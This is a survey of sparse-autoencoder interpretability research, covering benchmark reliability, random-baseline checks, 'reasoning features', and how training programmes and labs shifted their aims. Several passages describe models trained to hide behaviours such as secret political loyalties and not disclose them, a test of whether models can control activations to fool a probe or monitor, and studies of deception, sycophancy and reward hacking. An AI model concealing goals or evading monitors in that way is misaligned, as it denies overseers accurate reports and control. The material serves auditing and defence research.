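Researchers compare most new SAE designs on SAEBench, a set of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. David Chanin, one of its co-authors, later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran each test five times on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. He changed only the random seed, so any difference between a test's five scores was noise.

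| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal | How much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
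| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off 50 features damages the classifier for one class and spares the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Automated interpretation | How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact about a subject and leaves other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |

The last column shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ for one run of each to distinguish them with 95% confidence. For targeted probe perturbation, the required difference is almost as large as the score.

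Chanin also trained new SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends dropping both tests. The most reliable test was sae-probes, but even it had trouble with small differences. When he compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures clearly separated them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other 27, each of three training runs produced a different winner.

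By these thresholds, the gain from cosine scoring on Qwen3-8B is far larger than noise could explain. The gain of 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B is about the smallest difference that one run of sparse probing can detect on that model. This second comparison is inexact because Naihin and Stambler used eight datasets and Chanin's version of the test has five.

A higher SAEBench score doesn't show that an SAE beats a linear probe, because the benchmark mainly compares SAEs with one another. Results from studies that include probes differ, partly because the studies use different probes. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results for SAE classifiers on Gemma models, but their baseline used only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifier combine information from all the tokens, the apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution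 that this may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two studies also differed in other ways. Still, none of the later results overturns Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes add nothing on average to good standard methods.

### Steering and removing known concepts

The gap is larger for steering. The CLaS-Bench benchmark tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language, and its score combines the answer's language and relevance. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while steering with the same kind of difference computed on SAE features scored 42.3.

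The two methods worked best at different layers, 20 and 25, and those layers were selected from different sets. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore conclude only that the simpler procedure did better as a whole, not that the SAE features themselves caused the gap. The result agrees with AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap on that benchmark with supervision, but this requires examples of the concept, which loses one of the main advantages of an SAE.

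There is less new evidence on unlearning. SAEBench includes an unlearning test, but Chanin left it out of his audit because it needs chat models and the other tests use base models. The spurious correlation removal test measures a related skill. In one version, a classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which every doctor is a man, and researchers then try to remove gender's influence by switching off features. This test failed the audit, so good scores on it are weak evidence that SAEs can remove a concept cleanly. The earlier negative result on biological-weapons knowledge still stands.

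### Recovering known features from artificial data

Another way to test a dictionary is to create activations from features that researchers chose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a much larger scale than most earlier toy experiments. Its standard data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words. About two-thirds of them are arranged in hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together.

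Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 features each. They matched every SAE feature to the true feature it resembled most and measured two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences that it catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

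The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. If precision and recall are equal, the SAE feature is wrong about 12 times in every 100 that it is active, and the probe fewer than three times. Raising L0, the number of features active at once, improved recall but lowered precision, and no setting matched the probes.

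Every concept in this data is a single straight direction, as SAEs assume, so the errors cannot come from concepts that lie on curves. Goodfire's researchers blame such concepts for many failures on real models. Curves may still matter in language models, but SAEs have other problems.

One objection is that an SAE with 4,096 features can't represent 16,384, so it has to leave some out or mix them together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models also lack room for every feature, and that a good design should still recover some of them cleanly. That standard is fair for a practical tool, but it leaves open how much of the error a larger dictionary would remove.

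On the benchmark, matching pursuit SAEs, whose encoders search for features one at a time, gave the best reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstructions got better and the recovery got worse. The search seems to use accidental overlaps between directions, which lowers the reconstruction error without finding the right features.

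These scores do not carry over directly to real models, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features depend on one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the benchmark by pointing out that it reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the strong probing results of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported much lower recovery on simpler data. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct L0 of 20. When some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

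These percentages are probably too pessimistic for real models, because directions overlap more when there are only 100 dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.10 here but only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be harder because real features are correlated, but the extra dimensions would make it easier.

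They repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, and again TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka did best of the five designs they tested, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. So even when the true features are known, such choices can reverse the ranking of designs.

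### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues instead measured how well an SAE scores when part of it is random and cannot learn. If a high score shows that training has found meaningful features, this SAE should score much worse than a fully trained one.

They made three such versions. In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen encoder, each feature reads a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and its output vector. In the soft-frozen decoder, directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

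The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use the best one or five features. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, in which a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
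|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen features were also about as easy to describe as the trained ones. A language model that read their descriptions predicted when they were active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the trained SAE's features.

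Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. One reason is that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, a few are likely to match a concept such as "French text" by chance, and sparse probing selects those few.

That conclusion is sound, but the results are less damaging to SAEs than the headline comparison suggests. No random version matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder came within 0.03 of it on single-feature probing but fell 0.17 behind on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE on editing but was 0.13 behind on probing with five features. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so some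 real differences may have gone undetected.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a different direction that training found. In 2,304 dimensions, that is nearly 30 times the typical overlap between random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has almost no chance of closely matching a given true feature, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse on some measures. With the frozen encoder, for instance, descriptions were more than 70% accurate for only about 30% of features.

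Another possible defence is that SAE features are meaningful in groups, even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and steer individual features, and features that were meaningful only in groups would not support those uses. They add that even with five features, the best random version was only 3.0% to 7.9% less accurate than the trained SAE.

Heap and colleagues ran a related check, training SAEs normally on a randomised language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the SAEs got similar overall scores in several settings whether or not the language model had been trained. Some of what these scores measure must therefore come from the text or the network's basic structure, not from anything the model learned.

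Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three random versions alongside it and report the gap on each test. They did not apply the method to transcoders or crosscoders, so the results are not direct evidence about attribution graphs.

### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

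Several groups have used SAEs to look for features that represent reasoning. They usually choose the features whose activity differs most between texts in which a model works through a problem and other texts. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are common in reasoning texts, so this method would also choose a feature that responds only to those words.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text and found the words that activated each one most. Then they inserted a few of those words into text that involved no reasoning, using the original text as the control.

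They repeated this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The insertion activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, another language model wrote texts that activated them but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning texts to switch the feature off without changing the meaning. No feature passed all the tests. In a small experiment, steering with the features barely changed the model's benchmark results.

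Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why sparsity favours such words. Suppose reasoning text produces an activation that is the sum of two vectors of equal length. The first lies along a single direction for the word "wait", with a strength of 1. The second is spread over 100 directions with a strength of 0.1 each, because people can phrase an argument in many ways. If the directions are perpendicular and the L1 penalty has λ = 0.4, the best sparse code sets every strength below 0.2 to zero and reduces the rest by 0.2. "Wait" keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other 100 directions drop to zero, even though the dictionary contains all of them.

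The study defines a reasoning feature strictly. The feature must be active on reasoning, not respond to words that merely sound like reasoning, and stay active when the reasoning is reworded. The word-insertion test is also fairly easy to fail. Ma and colleagues inserted words in several ways and classified each feature by the largest effect. They compared that effect with the feature's activity on unaltered text rather than on real reasoning, so a feature could count as driven by words even if real reasoning activated it much more strongly.

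Ma and colleagues accept that words and reasoning often go together. They claim only that sparsity tends to pick up the words, but that is enough to cast doubt on labels that rest on activating examples alone, such as those for backtracking in Goodfire's dictionaries for R1. Andrey Galichin, who co-led the study of random SAEs, had earlier helped identify reasoning features by their response to a list of reasoning words, the kind of evidence these tests call into question.

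Attribution graphs rest on different evidence. For example, Anthropic's swap of Texas features for California ones supports a specific claim about one step in the model's calculation, and that claim doesn't require a general feature for reasoning.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

In 2025, Peng and colleagues argued that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. Neel Nanda holds a similar view. That distinction would explain much of the pattern in the results, because probing and steering benchmarks supply the concept and usually labelled examples too.

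The best-known example of discovery is OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used SAEs to look for the cause and found features that represent personas, or kinds of character. A probe trained to detect bad behaviour could have flagged the affected models, but it would not have led researchers to a persona as the explanation.

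The natural baseline for this kind of work is the difference between a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning. This difference vector is easy to compute and may steer the behaviour as well as dictionary features do, but it comes without a description. To show that the dictionary helped, researchers would need to measure whether people reach the right explanation sooner with features than with the difference vector and the model's own answers.

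SAEs can also help people explore a collection of texts. In a simple case, Google DeepMind's question-mark feature exposed an accidental difference between two datasets. Other groups have used SAEs to sort documents by topic. The random-SAE results matter less here, because a feature that picks out a real pattern in the texts is useful even if the language model never uses it. But the alternatives to SAEs are also stronger for this task. A count of punctuation marks would have revealed the missing questions, and a language model can read samples from two datasets and list the differences.

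Discovery is the most plausible use for SAEs on the known evidence. But in the clearest head-to-head test of that use, Anthropic's auditing game, the SAE brought no reliable improvement over a serious alternative, searching the training data.

A feature's label also needs checking before anyone relies on it. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a description based only on selected activating texts as weak evidence. They consider it moderate evidence if it predicts the feature's activity on new texts, and stronger if it also holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Descriptions of most of the "reasoning features" would have counted only as weak evidence.

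### Could neurons replace learned dictionaries?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) challenged the use of dictionaries for tracing circuits. Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to serve as units of explanation. If, as the title claims, a small number of neurons accounts for a model's behaviour on a task, researchers may be able to trace the circuit without training a dictionary first.

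Neurons are part of the model, so a graph of them would not need error nodes to correct for an inaccurate approximation of the MLPs. It would also not require training a cross-layer transcoder.

But a sparse circuit can still be hard to understand. If 100 neurons carried a calculation and each also responded to several unrelated things, the graph would be small, but researchers could not interpret it from the neurons' labels. This would be less of a problem if Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning. Anthropic's researchers had also expected graphs of ordinary neurons to give useful insights, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a dictionary adds. To find out, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that circuit studies compare SAE features with neurons and other units.

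| Job | Best evidence for dictionary methods | Best evidence against | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting known concepts | Cosine scoring raised single-feature accuracy on Qwen3-8B from 66.7% to 81.3% | No average gain over standard methods on 113 tasks with Gemma 2 9B | Linear probes remain the better choice |
| Steering | Supervised feature selection came close to LoRA on AxBench | 42.3 against 84.5 for average differences on Llama 3.1 8B | Simpler methods lead |
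| Unlearning | Little | Did worse than the baselines at removing knowledge of biological weapons | Behind, with little new evidence |
| Recovering true features | F1 of about 0.88 on artificial data | Probes reached 0.974, and partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on several tests | Partial success on artificial data, unproven on language models |
| Explaining reasoning | Feature swaps changed a two-step answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku as predicted | 45% to 90% of "reasoning features" responded to a few inserted words | Traced steps are better supported than general reasoning features |
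| Discovering unknown concepts | OpenAI's persona features | No reliable improvement in Anthropic's auditing game | The most promising use of SAEs, but not yet shown to beat its rivals |
| Supplying units for circuits | Cross-layer transcoders gave simpler graphs than ordinary transcoders | The claim that circuits are already sparse in neurons | Open |

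## How did sparse-autoencoder projects change in training programmes?

Training programmes for new AI safety researchers shifted from designing and scoring SAEs towards circuit tracing, probes, audits and studies of how models behave. The clearest evidence is mentors' advice to applicants, which began to change before Google DeepMind announced its cutback in March 2025. Several programmes continued work on dictionary learning afterwards.

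Most of these programmes pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. A mentor's project list shows what the mentor thinks is worth a newcomer's time, long before any papers appear. In MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London, and can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months, and Goodfire's fellowship lasts three. SPAR and LASR Labs also match newcomers with mentors. ARENA is a course, with a bootcamp of four to five weeks and a free online curriculum, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).

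The programmes also supply staff to the groups that build dictionaries. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time. By August 2025, seven of Neel Nanda's former MATS fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies.

### When SAEs were the main subject

MATS helped start the wave of SAE research. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, released in 2023 a few weeks before Anthropic's paper, grew out of a MATS project by Hoagy Cunningham, with Lee Sharkey as a mentor. In the abstract for a talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) called the method "a big focus" of recent work in the field.

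Many MATS projects from this period developed new kinds of dictionary. Anish Mudide designed Switch SAEs to reduce the compute needed for training, according to MATS's page about Mudide. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, which Anthropic credited in its circuit work, and Bart Bussmann's work on Matryoshka SAEs also came from MATS.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues changed what an SAE learns to preserve. They worried that an ordinary SAE may learn more about the structure of its training data than about the computations in the network. Their end-to-end SAE therefore tries to preserve the model's predictions:

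loss = KL(p ‖ p̂) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

Here p is the model's original prediction, p̂ is its prediction after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and KL measures how much the two differ. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A reconstruction of (3, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses the number that later layers use. A reconstruction of (1, 1) has a squared error of 4 but leaves the prediction unchanged, so it has a lower end-to-end loss despite its higher ordinary loss. Braun and colleagues found that their SAEs explained more of the model's performance with fewer features, and the features were just as easy to interpret.

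Other fellows worked on ways to score dictionaries. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* uses models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, because a board position provides a list of features that a good SAE should find, such as a knight on F3. Another MATS project automated the test for spurious correlation removal and introduced targeted probe perturbation. David Chanin, a MATS alumnus, recommended dropping these two SAEBench tests in 2026.

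MATS also produced some of the strongest evidence against SAEs. One of its projects, by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared SAEs with simple baselines on 113 classification tasks. Some of the researchers testing SAEs therefore came from the same programme, and often the same mentor's stream, as those improving them.

### What Neel Nanda told applicants

Nanda's preferences matter more than most because he has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Nanda (2025) wrote in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* that he had been "predominantly interested" in SAE projects in earlier rounds but was now less excited about them. He thought they were unlikely to be a silver bullet and expected to supervise a wider range of work. He wrote this on 6 February 2025, the month before his team announced its cutback.

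He still offered a long list of SAE projects, but none aimed to reconstruct activations more accurately. He wanted applicants to check whether feature descriptions were correct, since he suspected that many were far too general. He suggested studying a single feature in depth, including the cases where it should be active and isn't. He also suggested finding out why some features are active on more than 10% of tokens, a problem Gemma Scope 2 later addressed with a penalty. Finally, he asked for a convincing example of superposition in a real model, one where the concepts could not be combinations of a smaller set of perpendicular ones.

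The rest of the list covered reasoning models, model diffing and practical tasks. Applicants could, for instance, keep the first few lines of a model's reasoning, regenerate the rest, and see whether the answer changed. Nanda considered model diffing under-explored and suggested training a crosscoder on a model before and after it learned to reason. For practical tasks, he wanted a fair comparison with methods that do not use interpretability, and was happy for applicants to use probes or steering vectors if they worked.

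In his next call for applications, in August, Nanda said he was fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering networks. He preferred what he called model biology, the study of a model's high-level properties, and applied interpretability, which means doing something demonstrably useful. He now held basic science to a higher standard. He still considered SAEs a useful tool, but warned that applicants could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would work as well or better. Yet three of the five past projects he highlighted were about dictionary methods: the first transcoder paper, a study of hallucinations, and work on the flaws of SAEs.

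Neel Nanda's 2026 stream description on the MATS site (*Neel Nanda*) does not mention SAEs. The suggested subjects are detecting deception, explaining why a model did something concerning, and stopping models from realising that they are in a test. Fellows can use whichever method suits the problem, including reading the model's written reasoning. This is the pragmatic interpretability that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had adopted.

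According to the same description, he became more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability in the middle of 2024, so the 2025 cutback can't have caused the change in his advice. More likely, both came from the same run of disappointing results.

Such advice takes time to affect published papers. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* gives the timetable for the August 2025 round. Applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a trial problem, and about 32 of them went on to five weeks of online training that autumn. The best eight or so then did their main research between January and March 2026, with any extension after that, so some papers from this round could easily appear more than a year after the call for applications. Because of the same delay, many SAE papers from 2025 began as projects in 2024, when mentors were keener on the method.

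### Other mentors at MATS

The methods in Sharkey's project descriptions changed more than their purpose. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page of mentors' descriptions from before the cutback, he wrote that recent results had made him more open to applied projects, particularly ones using dictionary learning. His suggestions included finding features in audio models and completing an earlier effort to explain every part of a vision network. He also wanted to know how researchers could tell whether a network uses the features that dictionary learning finds.

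Lee Sharkey now supervises fellows with Lucius Bushnaq at Goodfire. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, he says he developed parameter decomposition because of the problems with dictionary learning. Fellows' projects are now expected to draw on at least parameter decomposition, manifolds or minimum description length, the idea that the best explanation is the shortest complete one. In an intermediate version, MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he asked only for a connection to stochastic parameter decomposition, the method his team published in June 2025.

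Sharkey still wants to reverse-engineer networks, and he argues in both the old and the new descriptions that this is one of the few ways to get assurances about capabilities such as deception. He also still values hands-on experience with SAEs and transcoders, provided that applicants know how these methods fail.

Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind changed his projects less. Before the cutback, he worked with SAEs "a lot" but did not require fellows to do so, and he already wanted to show that a model's internals could help with jailbreaks and hallucinations. According to MATS, his summer 2026 stream evaluates interpretability techniques on safety problems, partly by comparing them with baselines.

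Some of the change in MATS comes from having more mentors with different interests. The summer 2024 cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, according to MATS, while the summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The newer streams include one from Transluce, a research organisation that builds AI tools for analysing other AI systems. MATS's *Transluce* proposes projects on searching long transcripts and on behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking. Newcomers in 2026 therefore had far more alternatives to SAEs, even where individual mentors' interests had not changed.

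### What the paper list can show

None of the 20 newest papers on the MATS research list, dated from 14 September to 8 December 2026, has an abstract that presents SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders or a close variant as the main thing the paper builds, tests or uses. This sample covers only the end of the period. A yearly count of MATS papers by method would be a better measure of output, but MATS does not publish one, and its research list shows only featured and recent work up front.

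This is weak evidence of a decline. There is no matching snapshot from 2024, and even if these papers were a random sample, zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%. MATS also now covers a wider range of topics. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of presentations featured interpretability, whereas only three of the newest papers mainly study a model's internal representations or mechanisms. Others cover employment law, terrorism and data-centre power consumption.

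One of those three, *World Modeling in Transformers*, examines a model trained on random routes through Manhattan and traces the model's navigation errors to interference between superposed features for street intersections. This explanation depends on the theory behind dictionary learning, but the abstract does not specify how the researchers found the features.

The other two papers are about directions and probes. One describes a defence that plants a decoy direction in a model, so that an attacker who tries to remove the refusal direction removes the decoy instead. The other tests whether a model can control its activations well enough to fool a probe. Three of ten open models showed slight control. None learned to lower the score of a monitor that would flag its text, though one could raise it.

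*AuditBench*, also on the list, is the closest successor to the earlier work on scoring dictionaries. Its researchers, including Conmy and Sam Marks, trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked directly. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and measured how often it discovered the behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator. SAEBench scores cannot reveal this kind of failure, because they measure the dictionary without anyone using it to investigate a model.

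### What ARENA added

ARENA's course kept its SAE material and added other subjects around it. Callum McDougall, who created the course and was first author of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, posted exercises on superposition and SAEs on 29 November 2023, less than two months after Anthropic's first large result with the method.

At the end of February 2026, he announced eight new sets of exercises, each with one or two days of material.

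| New exercise set | What students work with |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | Classifiers for true and false statements, and for deception |
| Activation oracles | Language models that answer questions about activations |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders and connections between features |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuned models and steering |
| Science of misalignment | Changes to the test environment, to see why a model misbehaved |
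| Reasoning models | Resampled pieces of reasoning, and attention patterns |
| Model psychology | Steering vectors for personas |
| Investigator agents | AI agents that probe another model's behaviour in conversation |

Only the exercise set on attribution graphs is mainly about dictionary methods. Students code the graphs themselves, including the pruning step, then repeat the work with the open-source circuit tracer. The older SAE material remains, but McDougall split it in two because it had become very long. One part teaches students to use individual SAEs, and the other treats features as parts of circuits. The activation-oracle exercises include a model-diffing task, so students now also learn to compare models without training a crosscoder.

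The additions also teach students to doubt their results. In the emergent misalignment set, students have to work out why a steering experiment failed. Five of the eight sets belong to a new chapter, Alignment Science, in which students start from a behaviour and choose a method to explain it. This is close to the order of work Nanda recommends.

### Programmes that kept working on dictionaries

Anthropic's fellows have continued to use dictionary methods. When Anthropic announced its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, it cited as earlier interpretability research *Towards Monosemanticity* and a study that used simple probes to catch models with hidden harmful behaviour. The programme has since had more than 200 fellows, and Anthropic's main example of their interpretability work is the open-source circuit tracer. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the tracer with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors, according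 to Anthropic's job advertisement. Fellows also produced the turn-averaged SAEs of June 2026.

These projects are a small part of a broad programme. The circuit tracer is the only one of the first six outputs named in Anthropic's current call for fellows that is built on a dictionary method. The others include Petri, a tool for auditing models, and a study of how models pass on traits through unrelated data. Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects, so the mix reflects the company's priorities at least as much as the fellows' interests.

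At MATS, work on testing SAEs continued after enthusiasm for new designs faded. Before the cutback, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor from the research organisation FAR AI, had offered fellows projects on measuring whether SAE features are valid. Chanin then spent part of 2025 in the programme studying how SAEs learn wrong features when researchers choose the wrong L0, and adding matching pursuit SAEs to the SAELens library. He and Garriga-Alonso later created SynthSAEBench. But they also worked together on a MATS project that finds models' unstated biases, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications, without examining activations.

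Former fellows also maintain tools that others depend on. Neuronpedia (2026) credits Chanin with adding SynthSAEBench to SAELens, and Hanna with extending the circuit tracer to TopK transcoders trained at Meta. Outside the larger programmes, BluelightAI, which trains cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and builds classifiers from their features, offers remote fellowships. Linear probes are the obvious baseline for such classifiers.

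Goodfire's fellowship is harder to classify because it organised its research directions by question, so a fellow could have worked on dictionaries under several headings. Its call for autumn 2025 listed directions such as memorisation, scientific discovery and causal analysis, and did not name SAEs. But in November 2025 Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who offered a project on how representations change, published *Priors in Time*, which introduced a new dictionary design.

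LASR Labs and SPAR provide less evidence. The study that named feature absorption came partly from LASR, but it dates from 2024, before the cutback. SPAR's spring 2026 projects range from detecting engineered viruses to monitoring chip production. Their labels give each project's field, such as biosecurity or compute governance, but not its method, so they can't be used to count SAE projects.

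## Did these groups revise their aims or keep them?

Anthropic and Goodfire kept their final aims but changed what they wanted from dictionaries. Academic groups are harder to judge because they never shared a single aim.

A group can change its tool, its intermediate aim, or its final aim. The tool is its method, such as an SAE or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The intermediate aim is what the tool should produce, which in 2023 and 2024 was often a complete and accurate list of a model's features. The final aim is the purpose of that list, usually safer or better-designed models. A group can replace SAEs with CLTs without changing either aim. Giving up on a complete list is a larger change because it alters what counts as success.

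### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety, the idea of checking a complete list of a model's features for anything dangerous, appeals to safety researchers because it could support claims about a model's behaviour on all inputs. Anthropic's Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example "a model will never lie". Ordinary tests can't establish this because they measure typical behaviour on inputs that somebody thought to try. Olah suggests that researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one, but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

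Suppose a model had only 100 features, each either on or off. They could combine in more than a million trillion trillion ways, far too many to test, but a person could read descriptions of all 100 features in an afternoon. If none of the features could contribute to a lie, that person would have an argument that the model wouldn't lie, even on inputs nobody has tried.

That argument fails if the list is incomplete, since the dangerous concept may be missing, or if the features don't match what the model computes. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that their features for Claude 3 Sonnet were incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test how faithfully the features captured the model's computations. They also warned against reading too much into features for deception, because a model can know about lies, or be able to lie, without actually lying. A model that can follow the plot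 of a crime novel probably needs some representation of deception. An investigator who finds a deception feature on the list would still have to work out when the model uses it and for what, which is closer to what attribution graphs are for.

The size of these dictionaries is another obstacle. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years to read the roughly 12 million features in use in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Olah thought features might come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, so that a person could study the family instead of every member. Goodfire's work on curved groups of features later developed a similar idea. Olah also considered letting AI systems do the reading. He was prepared to accept this but preferred an analysis that people could do themselves, because anyone who relies on AI to audit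 AI has to decide whether to trust the auditor. By 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using Claude models to rank features and to run whole investigations.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's final aim has hardly changed. In an essay from April 2025, the month after Google DeepMind's announcement, Amodei wrote that he was increasingly focused on the chance to understand AI systems from the inside before they reach "an overwhelming level of power". The table compares this with statements by Anthropic's researchers.

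| Date | Statement by | Final aim | What the research should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Olah | Assurance that a model will never lie to people or manipulate them | A complete set of features |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | A practical contribution to AI safety | Good features for large commercial models |
| April 2025 | Amodei | A better outcome from powerful AI | An understanding of how models work, in time for it to matter |
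| December 2026 | Lindsey | Help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months | Ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words |

The last column shows the main revision, which came after the cutback. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* still described a map valid for all inputs as a long-term aim.

Anthropic's way of choosing research changed too. Olah argued in 2023 that a field as young as interpretability does better if researchers follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty, than if they work backwards from safety goals. A horizon of 6 to 18 months is close to the opposite policy. It resembles the approach Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier, but that team cited disappointing experiments, while Lindsey cited newer models that can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

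### Goodfire

Early on, Goodfire described SAEs as a means to an end. *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two Goodfire founders, described the company's plan to turn interpretability into products for open-source models. The founders also hoped to extract scientific knowledge from models of protein folding and the weather. When the company launched its first product, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called the product's SAEs "interpreter models", a name that describes their function rather than their mechanism.

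Tom McGrath, one of the founders, explained this choice of words in March 2025, in an exchange on X that Marks copied into the discussion of Google DeepMind's results. McGrath was puzzled by the decision to cut back on "fundamental SAE research". He preferred to speak of interpreter models because he and his colleagues were "attached to the end goal, not the details of methodology". He was excited that such models learn without labels, which he considered the only way to learn something new.

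In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentional Design* said almost the same thing, that the company was "not attached to any individual technique". McGrath was just as flexible about methods in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he gave "parameter decomposition or SAEs or whatever" as examples of progress in algorithms. He made the point about end goals 11 months before Goodfire posted notices that it had withdrawn its SAE service, so he did not invent it afterwards as an excuse for the withdrawal.

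Goodfire has expanded its end goal. In 2024, it wanted to help developers inspect and adjust existing models. Its 2026 essay describes intentional design, the use of interpretability to control what a model learns during training, as a "long-term north star". This extends the original aim, since both involve controlling a model through its internal parts. Goodfire also kept its scientific aim, and announced partnerships in materials science in July 2025 and in genomic medicine that September.

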